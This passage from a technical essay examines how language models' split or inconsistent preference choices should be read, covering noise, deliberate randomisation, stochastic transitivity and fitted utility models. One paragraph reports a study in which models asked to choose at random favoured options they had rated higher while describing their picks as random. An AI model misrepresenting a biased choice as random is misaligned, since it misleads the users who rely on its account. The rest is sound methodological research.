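Besides some technical conditions, the proof assumes only that a larger difference in momentary utility leads to a faster choice. When choices split evenly, the fraction equals 1, and the condition becomes that choices of y are slower than choices of x throughout the distribution. If x is worth 3 more than y to someone half the time and 1 less the other half, their choices split evenly even though x is worth 1 more on average. We can infer this from their slower choices of y.

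A model that answers in one token has no decision time in this sense, because it does about as much computation for a hard comparison as for an easy one of the same length. Researchers also don't need decision times for such a model, because softmax sampling adds noise of a known, symmetric form to the gap between two scores. The formula of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues is for cases where the shape of the noise is unknown.

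The criterion would be more valuable for models that reason first, since nobody knows how the variation between traces is distributed. The only obvious substitute for time is trace length, which is unproven. Length may reflect how complicated the descriptions are, or training that rewards short or thorough answers. Traces are also not always available in full. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return summaries instead. Before using trace length, a researcher should test it on pairs with a known difference in value, such as sums of money, to check that traces get shorter as the difference grows. The test would need many traces per pair, because Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that the point at which a model settles on an answer varies a lot between traces.

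### Randomising on purpose

People may also vary their choices deliberately. Suppose someone judges jobs by pay and by interest, and wants above all to avoid a bad score on either. One job scores 10 for pay and 0 for interest, and the other scores 0 for pay and 10 for interest. Each job has a worst score of 0, but tossing a coin between them gives an expected score of 5 for both pay and interest. In the formal model that Agranov and Ortoleva use, the person has several utility functions for money. They find the sure sum that is as good as the gamble under each function, and value the gamble at the lowest of these sums. A mixture can then be better than either of its parts. Under this theory, an even split means that the person prefers the mixture to both options, not that they are indifferent or choosing noisily.

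To test this, Agranov and Ortoleva had 80 students choose between lotteries. In the first part, the students answered each of ten questions three times, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after being told that the questions would repeat. Each student received the payout from one choice drawn at random from the two parts, so they had no reason to build a balanced portfolio.

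The rival theories predict different results for the later part, where the same question is asked three times in a row. If choices vary because a person's tastes or mood fluctuate, neither should change much over three consecutive questions. If choices vary because evidence is noisy, the person has no reason to gather more of it for a question they have just answered. On these assumptions, both theories predict the same answer three times, and only deliberate randomisation predicts that answers will keep varying.

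In the first part, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, and in the later part 71% did. Almost all the variation was in questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and differences in expected value explained little of it. On each of these hard questions, between 33% and 48% of the students varied their answers to the consecutive repeats. Three tosses of a fair coin would give mixed results 75% of the time, so most students can't have been choosing at random with equal odds on every hard question.

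Agranov and Ortoleva also offered to flip a coin for students who paid one token (five cents), and 29% accepted at least once. They class the behaviour of 61% of the students as consistent only with deliberate randomisation, and that of 23% as consistent with changing tastes or noisy evidence. In a final questionnaire, most of those who had varied their consecutive answers said they did so on purpose, often to hedge.

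In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney tested why people choose mixtures and found that random choice accounted for far more of these choices than hedging or incomplete preferences. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, argue that people sometimes reverse a choice because they are indifferent between the options. They showed 308 people fifteen menus of lotteries five times each, with the option to put off a choice at a small expected cost. About a quarter of the subjects made all 75 decisions in line with a complete ranking, and about half of these subjects had at least one tie in their ranking. Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as a general explanation because exact ties should be rare and should occur only between lotteries with very similar expected utilities. They concede that their data don't rule out tastes that shift between consecutive questions.

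That concession matters for language models because sampling adds fresh noise to every token, so a model has nothing like a mood that lasts through three one-token answers. If its scores for two options are equal and its earlier answers don't influence the later ones, it will give mixed answers to three repeats 75% of the time, whether or not they come in the same conversation. Given Agranov and Ortoleva's assumptions, variation between consecutive answers is strong evidence against simple noise in people, but in models it is what we should expect from simple noise.

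Most studies of model preferences send each question as a separate call. These calls share no memory, so a model cannot pick the kayak because it picked the storage account last time. To randomise on purpose, it would have to make each answer random on its own, and experiments suggest that models do this badly.

### Models that have to be random

Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player earns more when their choices match and the other when they differ. A predictable player loses to an observant opponent, so in equilibrium both must randomise. Six models, including Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, played each round in a fresh conversation. Each prompt had twelve versions, which varied the letters for the two actions and their order.

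In the simplest version, the model earned $20 for matching its opponent's action and $10 otherwise, whichever action it took. Against an opponent equally likely to take either action, both have the same expected payoff. After reasoning, Gemma took the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies, including those to versions with larger sums. Two other open-weight models did so in over 99% of their replies, and the three commercial models in 348 to 355 out of 360. None of the models was mixing, although the pooled share of each action was still close to one half.

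When Foster raised the prize for matching on one particular action to $80, the models took that action in 95% to 99.7% of replies, wherever it stood in the list. Position decided the choice when the actions were equally good but hardly mattered when one had a much larger prize. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that models handle ties by picking by position. It also answers an objection to the evidence from identical portfolios, because the two actions here had separate descriptions and weren't copies of each other. But Foster doubled the prize at each step, so the game doesn't show how large an advantage position can override.

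Immediate answers were less regular. Gemma chose the first-listed action 78% of the time. Nemotron, another open-weight model, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Averaging over the two orders removes this letter preference only if each option also gets each letter equally often.

Foster also tested the models without the game, telling them to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. No model did this reliably on its own. Showing a model its earlier choices didn't solve the problem, but giving it access to a random-number generator greatly improved the results. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), an earlier study of games, similarly found that stronger models randomised when the prompt hinted that they should and supplied random numbers, while weaker models remained largely deterministic.

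Preferences can also influence choices that should be random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they could read a clock and use the time as a source of randomness. In their answers, the models mostly presented these picks as random.

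The language of a prompt can affect a model's choices as much as the model's preferences do. When *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to simulate a fair coin, Kimi-k2.5 split its answers almost evenly in English but gave the same answer every time in Chinese. So a model with no preference may still produce a lopsided result when it tries to simulate a coin toss.

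None of these experiments repeats Agranov and Ortoleva's test on a model's own preferences. Foster's comes closest because it includes records of earlier choices, but its prompt prescribes the probabilities. A direct version would ask a model the kayak question three times in one conversation and tell it about the repeats. The researcher would have to account for both fresh sampling noise and habits in how models produce sequences. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had models generate random numbers. Sequences from models with further training most often contained no repetitions, whereas truly random sequences and those from a model trained only to predict text most often contained three. A model might therefore switch from the kayak to the storage account only because a repeated answer looks less random.

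With a language model, unlike with a person, the researcher can write either first answer into the conversation and read the scores for the second. If the earlier answer has no influence, the scores will be the same either way. If the model leans away from whichever option the conversation shows it choosing, it could be mixing deliberately or following a habit of avoiding repetition. The researcher can then repeat the test on a pair with an obvious winner, where such a habit should also weaken the better option's lead. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students hedged almost exclusively on hard questions, so a lean that appears only on close pairs would be better evidence of deliberate mixing.

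The table compares the theories.

| Theory | Meaning of an even split | Deciding observation | On a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value plus noise | The average values are equal or very close | Both options fall on the same side of one half against any third option | Easy if the scores are readable, otherwise it takes many answers |
| Indifference | The options are tied in a complete ranking | No third option separates them, or the chooser accepts "either" consistently across menus | Possible, but passing is weak evidence |
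| Indecisiveness | The ranking has a gap | A third option separates them, or the chooser never takes either when both are available | Possible, but a mixture of orderings can produce the same choice probabilities |
| Experimentation | The options are tied, while a slight lean may be a strict preference | A better option is never the less frequent choice in any menu | Possible, but sampling around one ranking always passes |
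| Evidence accumulation | A hard tie if slow, an easy tie or a changing preference if fast | Decision time | Unavailable for one-token answers, and trace length is unproven |
| Deliberate randomisation | The mixture is better than either option | Varied answers to announced repeats, or paying for a coin flip | Only within one conversation, with controls for sampling noise and avoidance of repetition |

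## Incoherence: cycles and mixtures of rankings

A choice probability for a single pair cannot be incoherent, because some ranking fits any split between two options. With three options, the probabilities constrain one another. If a model usually picks the kayak over the storage account and the storage account over a restaurant voucher, then under a single ranking it should also usually pick the kayak over the voucher. How strongly it should favour the kayak depends on the kind of noise in its choices.

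### Three forms of stochastic transitivity

Here p(x,y) is the probability of picking x over y, after correction for position. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, each form of stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for p(x,z).

| Form | Minimum for p(x,z) | Minimum if p(x,y) = 0.7 and p(y,z) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One half | 0.5 |
| Moderate | The smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z) | 0.7 |
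| Strong | The larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z) | 0.8 |

Strong stochastic transitivity implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form, as *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes. A cycle, in which the model usually picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, clearly violates the weak form.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes the kind of utility model that corresponds to each form. Under the strong form, a choice probability depends only on the utilities of the two options. The moderate and weak forms also allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others:

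p(x,y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / c(x,y) ),

where u is utility, c is the difficulty of the comparison, and F is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare. Two with different operating systems, speeds and storage are hard to compare, even if the gap in value is the same. The moderate form holds when difficulties behave like distances, so that comparing x with z is never harder than the other two comparisons combined. The weak form sets no such limit.

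A failure of the strong form therefore doesn't rule out a single ranking. If a chooser picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z only 60% of the time, both the strong and the moderate forms fail. But the ranking x, y, z still explains the choices if x and z are very hard to compare.

### Which kinds of noise satisfy which form

If every option's utility receives independent noise from the same distribution, the strong form must hold. The probability of picking x over y is then the same increasing function of u(x) − u(y) for every pair. The gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. Neither gap is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each, and p(x,z) is at least as large as p(x,y) and p(y,z). Softmax sampling around fixed utilities is one example, since it is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise from the same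 distribution to each utility and picking the highest. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) includes a proof of the weaker result that such noise rules out cycles.

A Thurstonian model with a separate spread for each option, like that of Mazeika and colleagues, guarantees only the moderate form. Let the utilities of x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The model then picks x over y more than 99.9% of the time, y over z 57.9% of the time, and x over z 65.5% of the time. The strong form would require more than 99.9% for x over z. The model violates it because the utility of z varies so much, even though the mean utilities follow a single ranking.

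The proof that the moderate form always holds is short. Let d(x,y) = √(σ_x² + σ_y²), so that p(x,y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / d(x,y)). Let m be the smaller of the ratios (μ_x − μ_y) / d(x,y) and (μ_y − μ_z) / d(y,z), neither of which is negative. Then

μ_x − μ_z ≥ m · [d(x,y) + d(y,z)] ≥ m · d(x,z).

The last step works because d(x,z) is at most σ_x + σ_z, which is at most d(x,y) + d(y,z). The ratio for x and z is therefore at least m, so p(x,z) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. The result also covers correlated normal utilities, because the standard deviation of a difference still satisfies d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z). Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) also list models with normal noise among those that satisfy the moderate form in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*.

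With other kinds of noise, even the weak form can fail. Suppose each utility is drawn independently from three equally likely numbers: 2, 4 or 9 for x; 1, 6 or 8 for y; and 3, 5 or 7 for z. Every average is 5, yet x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with probability 5/9.

### Mixtures and their limits

A mixture of rankings can produce a more pronounced cycle. Suppose a model follows the ranking x > y > z a third of the time, y > z > x another third, and z > x > y the rest. Two of the three rankings put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x, so the model makes each of these choices with probability 2/3, even though every individual choice follows a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

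Mixtures can't produce every cycle, however. Any single ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x". For any mixture of rankings, it follows that

1 ≤ p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2.

No mixture of rankings can produce a cycle of three certain choices, because their probabilities add up to 3, above the limit of 2. The same is true of a cycle in which each choice has a probability of 0.7, for a total of 2.1. The limit also applies to random utility models in the usual broad sense, because each draw of the utilities puts the options in some order.

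Fitting one ranking doesn't imply fitting a mixture of rankings, or the reverse. The earlier example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 fits one ranking, but the probabilities around the cycle add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so no mixture fits. Condorcet's example fits a mixture but no single ranking.

Choices between incomparable options can also look incoherent. In an example that Ok and Tserenjigmid adapt from the psychologist Amos Tversky, a New Yorker tosses a coin to choose between trips to Paris and Rome, and still does so after a one-dollar discount on Paris. This violates the strong form. The New Yorker would always choose the discounted Paris trip over the original one, so the strong form requires them to always choose it over Rome too. Ok and Tserenjigmid see nothing irrational in the behaviour.

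A slight lean can even turn this example into a cycle. Suppose a model picks Paris over Rome 51% of the time, Rome over the cheaper Paris 51% of the time, and the cheaper Paris over Paris every time. The weak form then fails, and no mixture of rankings fits exactly, because 0.51 + 0.51 + 1 = 2.02, which exceeds the limit of 2. As with the falls on the ladders of outcomes, such a cycle is much better evidence of incoherence when all its choice rates are far from one half.

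### Chawla and colleagues' test of seven models

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong form on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, the models compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders. They had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Cities and isotopes have a correct ranking, so inconsistency in those tasks may have nothing to do with values.

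For each task, the researchers sorted the items by their average win rate against the others. For every three items x, y and z in that order, they measured how far p(x,z) fell short of the larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z). Sampling error alone would produce some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the difference between two items' average win rates, requiring only that the probability never fall as the difference grows. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers as the original.

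The actual shortfall exceeded the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling answers to different wordings could create such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. For all 27 pairs of model and task in their table, the shortfall was larger than the simulated average in all eight. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 0.092 (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas), so the statistically significant violations include both negligible and substantial ones.

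The simulation only approximates identical noise around one ranking. Average win rates bunch together near 0 and 1, so the same difference in win rate can represent a larger gap in utility at the ends of the ranking than in the middle.

The labels are a more serious problem. According to the paper's algorithm, each pair gets two random letters, which stay the same in all wordings and both orders. If a model favours certain letters, as Foster found with Nemotron, one item in the pair gets the same advantage under all eight conditions. The next pair has different letters and so a different bias. A model with one stable ranking could then break the strong form under every condition. The main text describes the results as robust to label bias, but the appendix reports controls only for wording and order. Drawing new letters for every answer would rule out this explanation.

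### What a failure of the strong form can rule out

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This holds under their definition, which gives every option independent noise from the same distribution, but not for random utility models in general. They cite the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues as an example, but that model can violate strong transitivity if one option has a much larger spread than the others, as shown above.

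If the labels didn't cause their results, the results are still evidence against a single ranking with identical independent noise. They are therefore also evidence against softmax sampling around a fixed set of utilities, which is the natural explanation for a model that answers in one token. But several of the seven models reason before answering, and reasoning need not produce equal noise for every item.

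A researcher would need failures of moderate stochastic transitivity to reject a single ranking with a different normal spread for each item. The cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman is one such failure, if all three leans are real and not sampling error. The paper doesn't show how common such failures are. Its table of controls covers the strong form and a measure called MST, which concerns products of probabilities around a cycle, not moderate stochastic transitivity.

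### How many rankings does a model need?

Chawla and colleagues propose that the inconsistencies come from a mixture of orderings. In their statistical model, each answer follows one of up to five sets of scores. Set k has a probability of π_k. Once the model has drawn a set, it tosses a fair coin with probability α_k and otherwise follows Luce's rule:

p(x,y) = Σ_k π_k · [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_xk − θ_yk))) ],

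where θ_xk is the score of item x in set k. The coin-flip rate is the same for every pair within a set, so this term can't represent a model that tosses a coin only on hard pairs.

They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k). This number is 2 when two rankings each govern half the answers, and about 1.4 when one governs 90% and the other 10%. The table shows their estimates, with an asterisk where the fit did not converge well.

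| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In eight of the 28 cases the estimate is 1.00, so the fitted model contains only one ranking. The test for strong transitivity still found excess violations in these cases, so a mixture evidently doesn't explain all of them. Under fixed wording and order, the median excess for Gemma 3 12B on half-lives was 0.041, larger than the 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B on the car dilemmas, where the estimate was almost four rankings. Estimates close to 5 also call for caution, because 5 is the maximum the fit allows. In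 trials on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

Some of the fitted rankings make sense as moral views. The largest component of human answers to the car dilemmas covers 59% of the choices and favors saving children and pregnant women. Another covers 26% and favors saving lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking that resembles the largest human one, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's two rankings are harder to interpret. For example, one favors sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

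A model can have several rankings without having several systems of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its components, which together account for 41% of the choices, but 41st in its dominant component. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. The model's belief about Denver seems unstable, and Chawla and colleagues describe such cases as structured confusion.

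They also tested whether the extra rankings improve prediction. They repeatedly hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single set of scores in most cases, and gained most on half-lives and the car dilemmas. This is good evidence against Luce's rule with one ranking. But they didn't try one ranking with free variances, which has its own estimation problems, and they concede that correlated noise could be mistaken for several rankings.

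### Wasson and colleagues' test of moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast) pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats; in another, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike.

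The descriptions came in six groups of seven, from the most to the least severe. Each group gives 21 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders. Six groups, five models and two orders make 60 choice sets. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers read the probabilities from the first token, so the results contain no sampling error.

| Requirement | Choice sets that meet it |
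|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more probable answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| The same, with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The first result is better than it may look, because if each of the 21 leans were random, they would form a consistent ranking only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, 6 of them decisively. No set from Gemini or Llama 4 fitted a mixture.

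However, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group. In Grok's fourth severity group, the swap moved physical care from first to sixth place.

Position bias could produce both a consistent ranking and its reversal. Suppose the questions follow a fixed list of principles and always present the earlier principle first. A model that always picks the first description will then fit one ranking perfectly, and swapping the order will reverse that ranking. A ranking that appears in only one presentation order is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks the principles. Correcting for position within each severity group before testing transitivity would be more informative.

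The models looked more coherent when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles. For four of the five models, the averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets of probabilities did.

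If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too. Averaging sets that don't fit a mixture can also produce one that does. Fit to a single ranking can be either gained or lost by averaging. For example, suppose one set has p(x,y) = 0.9, p(y,z) = 0.6 and p(x,z) = 0.9, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs. Each set fits a single ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

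The paper's claim that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets is correct for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2. In the detailed results, GPT-5.2 followed its averaged ranking in the fourth severity group, decisively and in both orders.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Both teams' results could be right, because the teams use different standards for fitting a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues count a set as fitting one ranking if every lean is in the direction the ranking predicts, whatever its size. Chawla and colleagues compare the mixture with a single ranking that must also predict the size of every lean through Luce's rule. Many of the sets that fit one ranking in the moral study might fail that stricter test.

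The moral study, by Wasson and colleagues, tests mixtures more strictly than Chawla and colleagues do. It requires a nearly exact fit, whereas Chawla and colleagues ask whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking. The moral study's paper has a blank in place of the number for the largest miss allowed. Suppose a model picks x over y 99.9% of the time, y over z 99.9% of the time and x over z 99% of the time. No mixture fits exactly, because any ranking that puts z above x must also put y above x or z above y. Such rankings can make up at most 0.2% of the mixture, but the model picks z over x 1% of the time. At least three of the eight decisive sets fail the mixture test, so a model can fail it while making very orderly choices.

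The studies also pool their data differently. Chawla and colleagues checked transitivity within each wording and order, but they fitted their mixture to answers pooled over all eight conditions. Some of the rankings they found may therefore reflect particular wordings or orders. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, which removes order as a source of apparent mixtures.

The two studies also tested different models, and reasoning could itself create a mixture if different traces lead a model to apply different rankings. A set of seven principles contains 35 triples, while a set of 50 items contains 19,600, so a model with occasional cycles can easily produce none in a small set and many in a large one. Fitting the same candidate statistical models to both data sets, and comparing them by one criterion, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

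### Variation within and between wordings

Separating the answers to a single pair by wording also shows how much of an even split the wording accounts for. Let p_w be the probability of choosing the kayak under wording w, and let p̄ be the average over equally common wordings. The variance of a single answer, scored 1 for the kayak and 0 for the storage account, then splits in the same way as it did for reasoning traces:

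p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w.

The average of p_w(1 − p_w) is the variation within wordings, and the variance of p_w is the variation between them. When the overall rate is 0.5, the two add up to 0.25.

| Choice probability under each half of the wordings | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
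| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At one extreme, every wording gives an even split, and at the other, the wording fully determines each answer. Si makes the same distinction for groups of people. If 60% of choices go to one product, each person may choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose it.

Sampling error inflates the variation between wordings. If the true rate is 0.5 under every wording and a researcher collects ten answers to each, the observed rates still have a variance of about 0.025, a tenth of the total. The researcher can correct for this by subtracting the average of p̂_w(1 − p̂_w) / (n − 1), where p̂_w is the observed rate and n the number of answers per wording.

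Testing enough wordings also matters. If half of all possible wordings favour the kayak and half favour the storage account, four randomly chosen wordings will all favour the same option one time in eight, and collecting more answers to those four would not reveal that other wordings favour the other option. The data that Chawla and colleagues collected could be broken down by wording for every pair, but their paper doesn't report this breakdown.

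A model can rank options consistently under each wording even if its rankings differ between wordings. If cycles remain within a single wording, something other than the change of wording must be causing them. Even if wording makes no difference, a model could still have a mixture of rankings, because it might draw a new one for every answer.

### A ranking mixed with its reverse

Suppose a model ranks all 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* from best to worst, then follows this ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half. For any pair, such as the asteroid strike and the gift of ten dollars, one ranking favours the first outcome and the other favours the second, so the choice probability is 0.5. A model that values all 500 outcomes equally and answers at random gives the same result for every pair.

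All three forms of stochastic transitivity hold, and a utility model with the same value for every outcome fits perfectly. If each question is a separate call, no number of answers about pairs can distinguish a model that mixes a ranking and its reverse equally from one that is indifferent. This is true only when the mixture is exactly equal. If the model follows the ranking 60% of the time and its reverse 40%, it picks the higher-ranked outcome 60% of the time, whether the two outcomes are neighbours or at opposite ends of the ranking. With ordinary noise around one ranking, it would pick the higher-ranked outcome more often when the two were further apart.

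Offering three options at once would reveal the difference. A model that alternates between a ranking and its reverse picks the option ranked first or last, never the middle one, while an indifferent model picks each a third of the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid score random choices from 0 to 1 by how consistent the choices are with a preference relation, complete or incomplete. The equal mixture of a ranking and its reverse scores 0 and universal indifference scores 1 when menus of every size are included, but both score 1 when only pairs are offered. Ok and Tserenjigmid compare such a mixture to a politician who tosses a coin each day to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or a committed socialist.

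The remaining method that uses only pairs is to ask several questions in one conversation. Take five pairs with no outcome in common. If the model follows either a ranking or its reverse throughout the conversation, all five answers will agree with whichever one it follows. Independent coin tosses would all agree with one or the other only one time in sixteen. Because the pairs share no outcomes, transitivity places no constraint on the five answers, so a model can't produce this pattern just by staying logically consistent with its earlier answers.

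The researcher doesn't have to know the ranking beforehand. Over many conversations, a persistent mixture would make the answers to different pairs vary together, and the researcher can use this pattern to tell which outcomes belong on the same side. The test fails if the model draws a new ranking for every answer, even within a conversation, because its answers about pairs would then be as independent as those of an indifferent model.

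## What the variance term of a fitted utility model absorbs

Studies of model preferences seldom stop at single pairs. Most fit a utility to every option and draw their conclusions from the fitted numbers. Mazeika and colleagues use the Thurstonian model, in which each option's utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, or spread. The variance term is σ². The draws are independent, so the difference between two of them is also normally distributed, with mean μ_x − μ_y and variance σ_x² + σ_y². This gives

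P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ).

The fraction divides the average advantage of x by how much that advantage varies from one choice to the next. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns this ratio into a probability, so a ratio of 0 gives 0.5 and a ratio of 1 gives 0.84.

The choice probability depends only on the ratio of the difference in means to the combined spread. If the means differ by 0.1 and both spreads are 0.5, the ratio is 0.14 and the choice probability is 0.556. Both stay the same if the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 5. The first case is a near-tie and the second is a much larger preference with much more noise, but answers about this one pair can't distinguish them, however many are collected.

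A fit also has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and every spread by ten. Researchers therefore fix the zero and the unit by convention. Zhou and Ackerman centre their utilities on zero, and *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets a common spread to 1. A gap of 1 between two utilities is large or small only relative to the other options in the same fit.

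### What other pairs add

Suppose the model also compares x and y with a worse option (mean −2) and a better one (mean 3), each with a spread of 0.5.

| Choice | Near-tie (means 0.1 and 0, spreads 0.5) | Noisy preference (means 1 and 0, spreads 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| x over the worse option | 0.999 | 0.725 |
| y over the worse option | 0.998 | 0.655 |
| x over the better option | 0.000 | 0.345 |
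| y over the better option | 0.000 | 0.275 |

An option with a wide spread is chosen at rates closer to 50% against every other option, so it loses fairly often to bad options and wins fairly often against good ones. With enough options, a fit can use this pattern to separate spreads from means. After the zero and the unit are fixed, n options give 2n − 2 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities. Three options give four unknowns but only three probabilities. Four options give six of each, which leaves no extra probabilities for checking the model, so a test needs at least five options.

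In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fitted 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to 8,965 pairs. Each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs on average. The fitting procedure starts from provisional values and adjusts them to bring the predicted choice rates closer to the observed ones.

Choosing mostly pairs with similar fitted utilities is a poor way to estimate spreads, because two options with equal means split evenly whatever their spreads are. If the means are known, one answer about a pair that splits 84 to 16 carries about 35 times as much information about the spread as one answer about a pair that splits 56 to 44. Choosing close pairs is a good way to put neighbouring options in order, and Mazeika and colleagues report that it predicts choices better than random sampling with the same number of questions.

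### Where each source of an even split ends up

If a model values two options equally, the fit correctly gives them equal means. It also gives them equal means if the model always picks the first option in a pair and the researcher averages over both orders. Equal fitted means therefore do not establish that the model values the options equally.

The fit absorbs sampling noise into the overall scale. The Thurstonian model assumes normal noise, but a suitably stretched normal curve matches the softmax formula for two options to within one percentage point. Temperature changes only the scale, so sampling noise is the most harmless thing a fit can absorb.

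Position effects distort the fit more, because averaging over both orders shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. If four options are spaced one logit apart and the position effect is 3 logits, the averaged choice rate between neighbours is 55%. A fit with equal spreads that matched this rate would predict 65% for the best option over the worst, but the averaged rate is 75%, so no single scale fits both.

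A position effect that depends on content can also make some options look more variable than others. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measured how often swapping the order of two options changed a model's answer. In one set of comparisons, the rate was 9.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers varied one attribute in the material, DeepSeek's rate was 33.7% for one value and 54.2% for the other. In a preference study, options that provoked a stronger position effect would have choice rates closer to 50% when averaged over both orders, and the fit would give those options larger variances.

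The Thurstonian model handles changes of wording well if each wording shifts the utility of one option, say a kayak, by a random, normally distributed amount and has no related effect on other options. The kayak's variance then accounts for those shifts. The model handles them less well when a wording moves several options together. Suppose some wordings raise the utility of every gift of money and others lower it, with a standard deviation of 2, while each outcome also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the mean utilities differ by 1, the language model picks the better of two gifts 92% of the time, but picks a gift over a slightly worse kayak only 68% of the time. The fitted model has a single variance for each gift. If that variance is small, the predicted rate is 92% for both comparisons. If it is large enough to give 68% against the kayak, the predicted rate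 between two gifts is 63%.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that an average of several Thurstonian models need not be Thurstonian. So even if a separate Thurstonian model fits the choices under each wording perfectly, a single one may fit the pooled choices badly.

Unusable answers can also create even splits. When a reply names neither option, Zhou and Ackerman give each option half a vote. If a model refuses to answer 40% of questions about an outcome and otherwise always picks it, its recorded rate is 80%. The fit would assign that outcome a wide spread. An outcome with a truly wide spread would still win nearly every time against a bad enough alternative, whereas this one would stay at 80%, so a study can distinguish the two if it includes some extreme outcomes.

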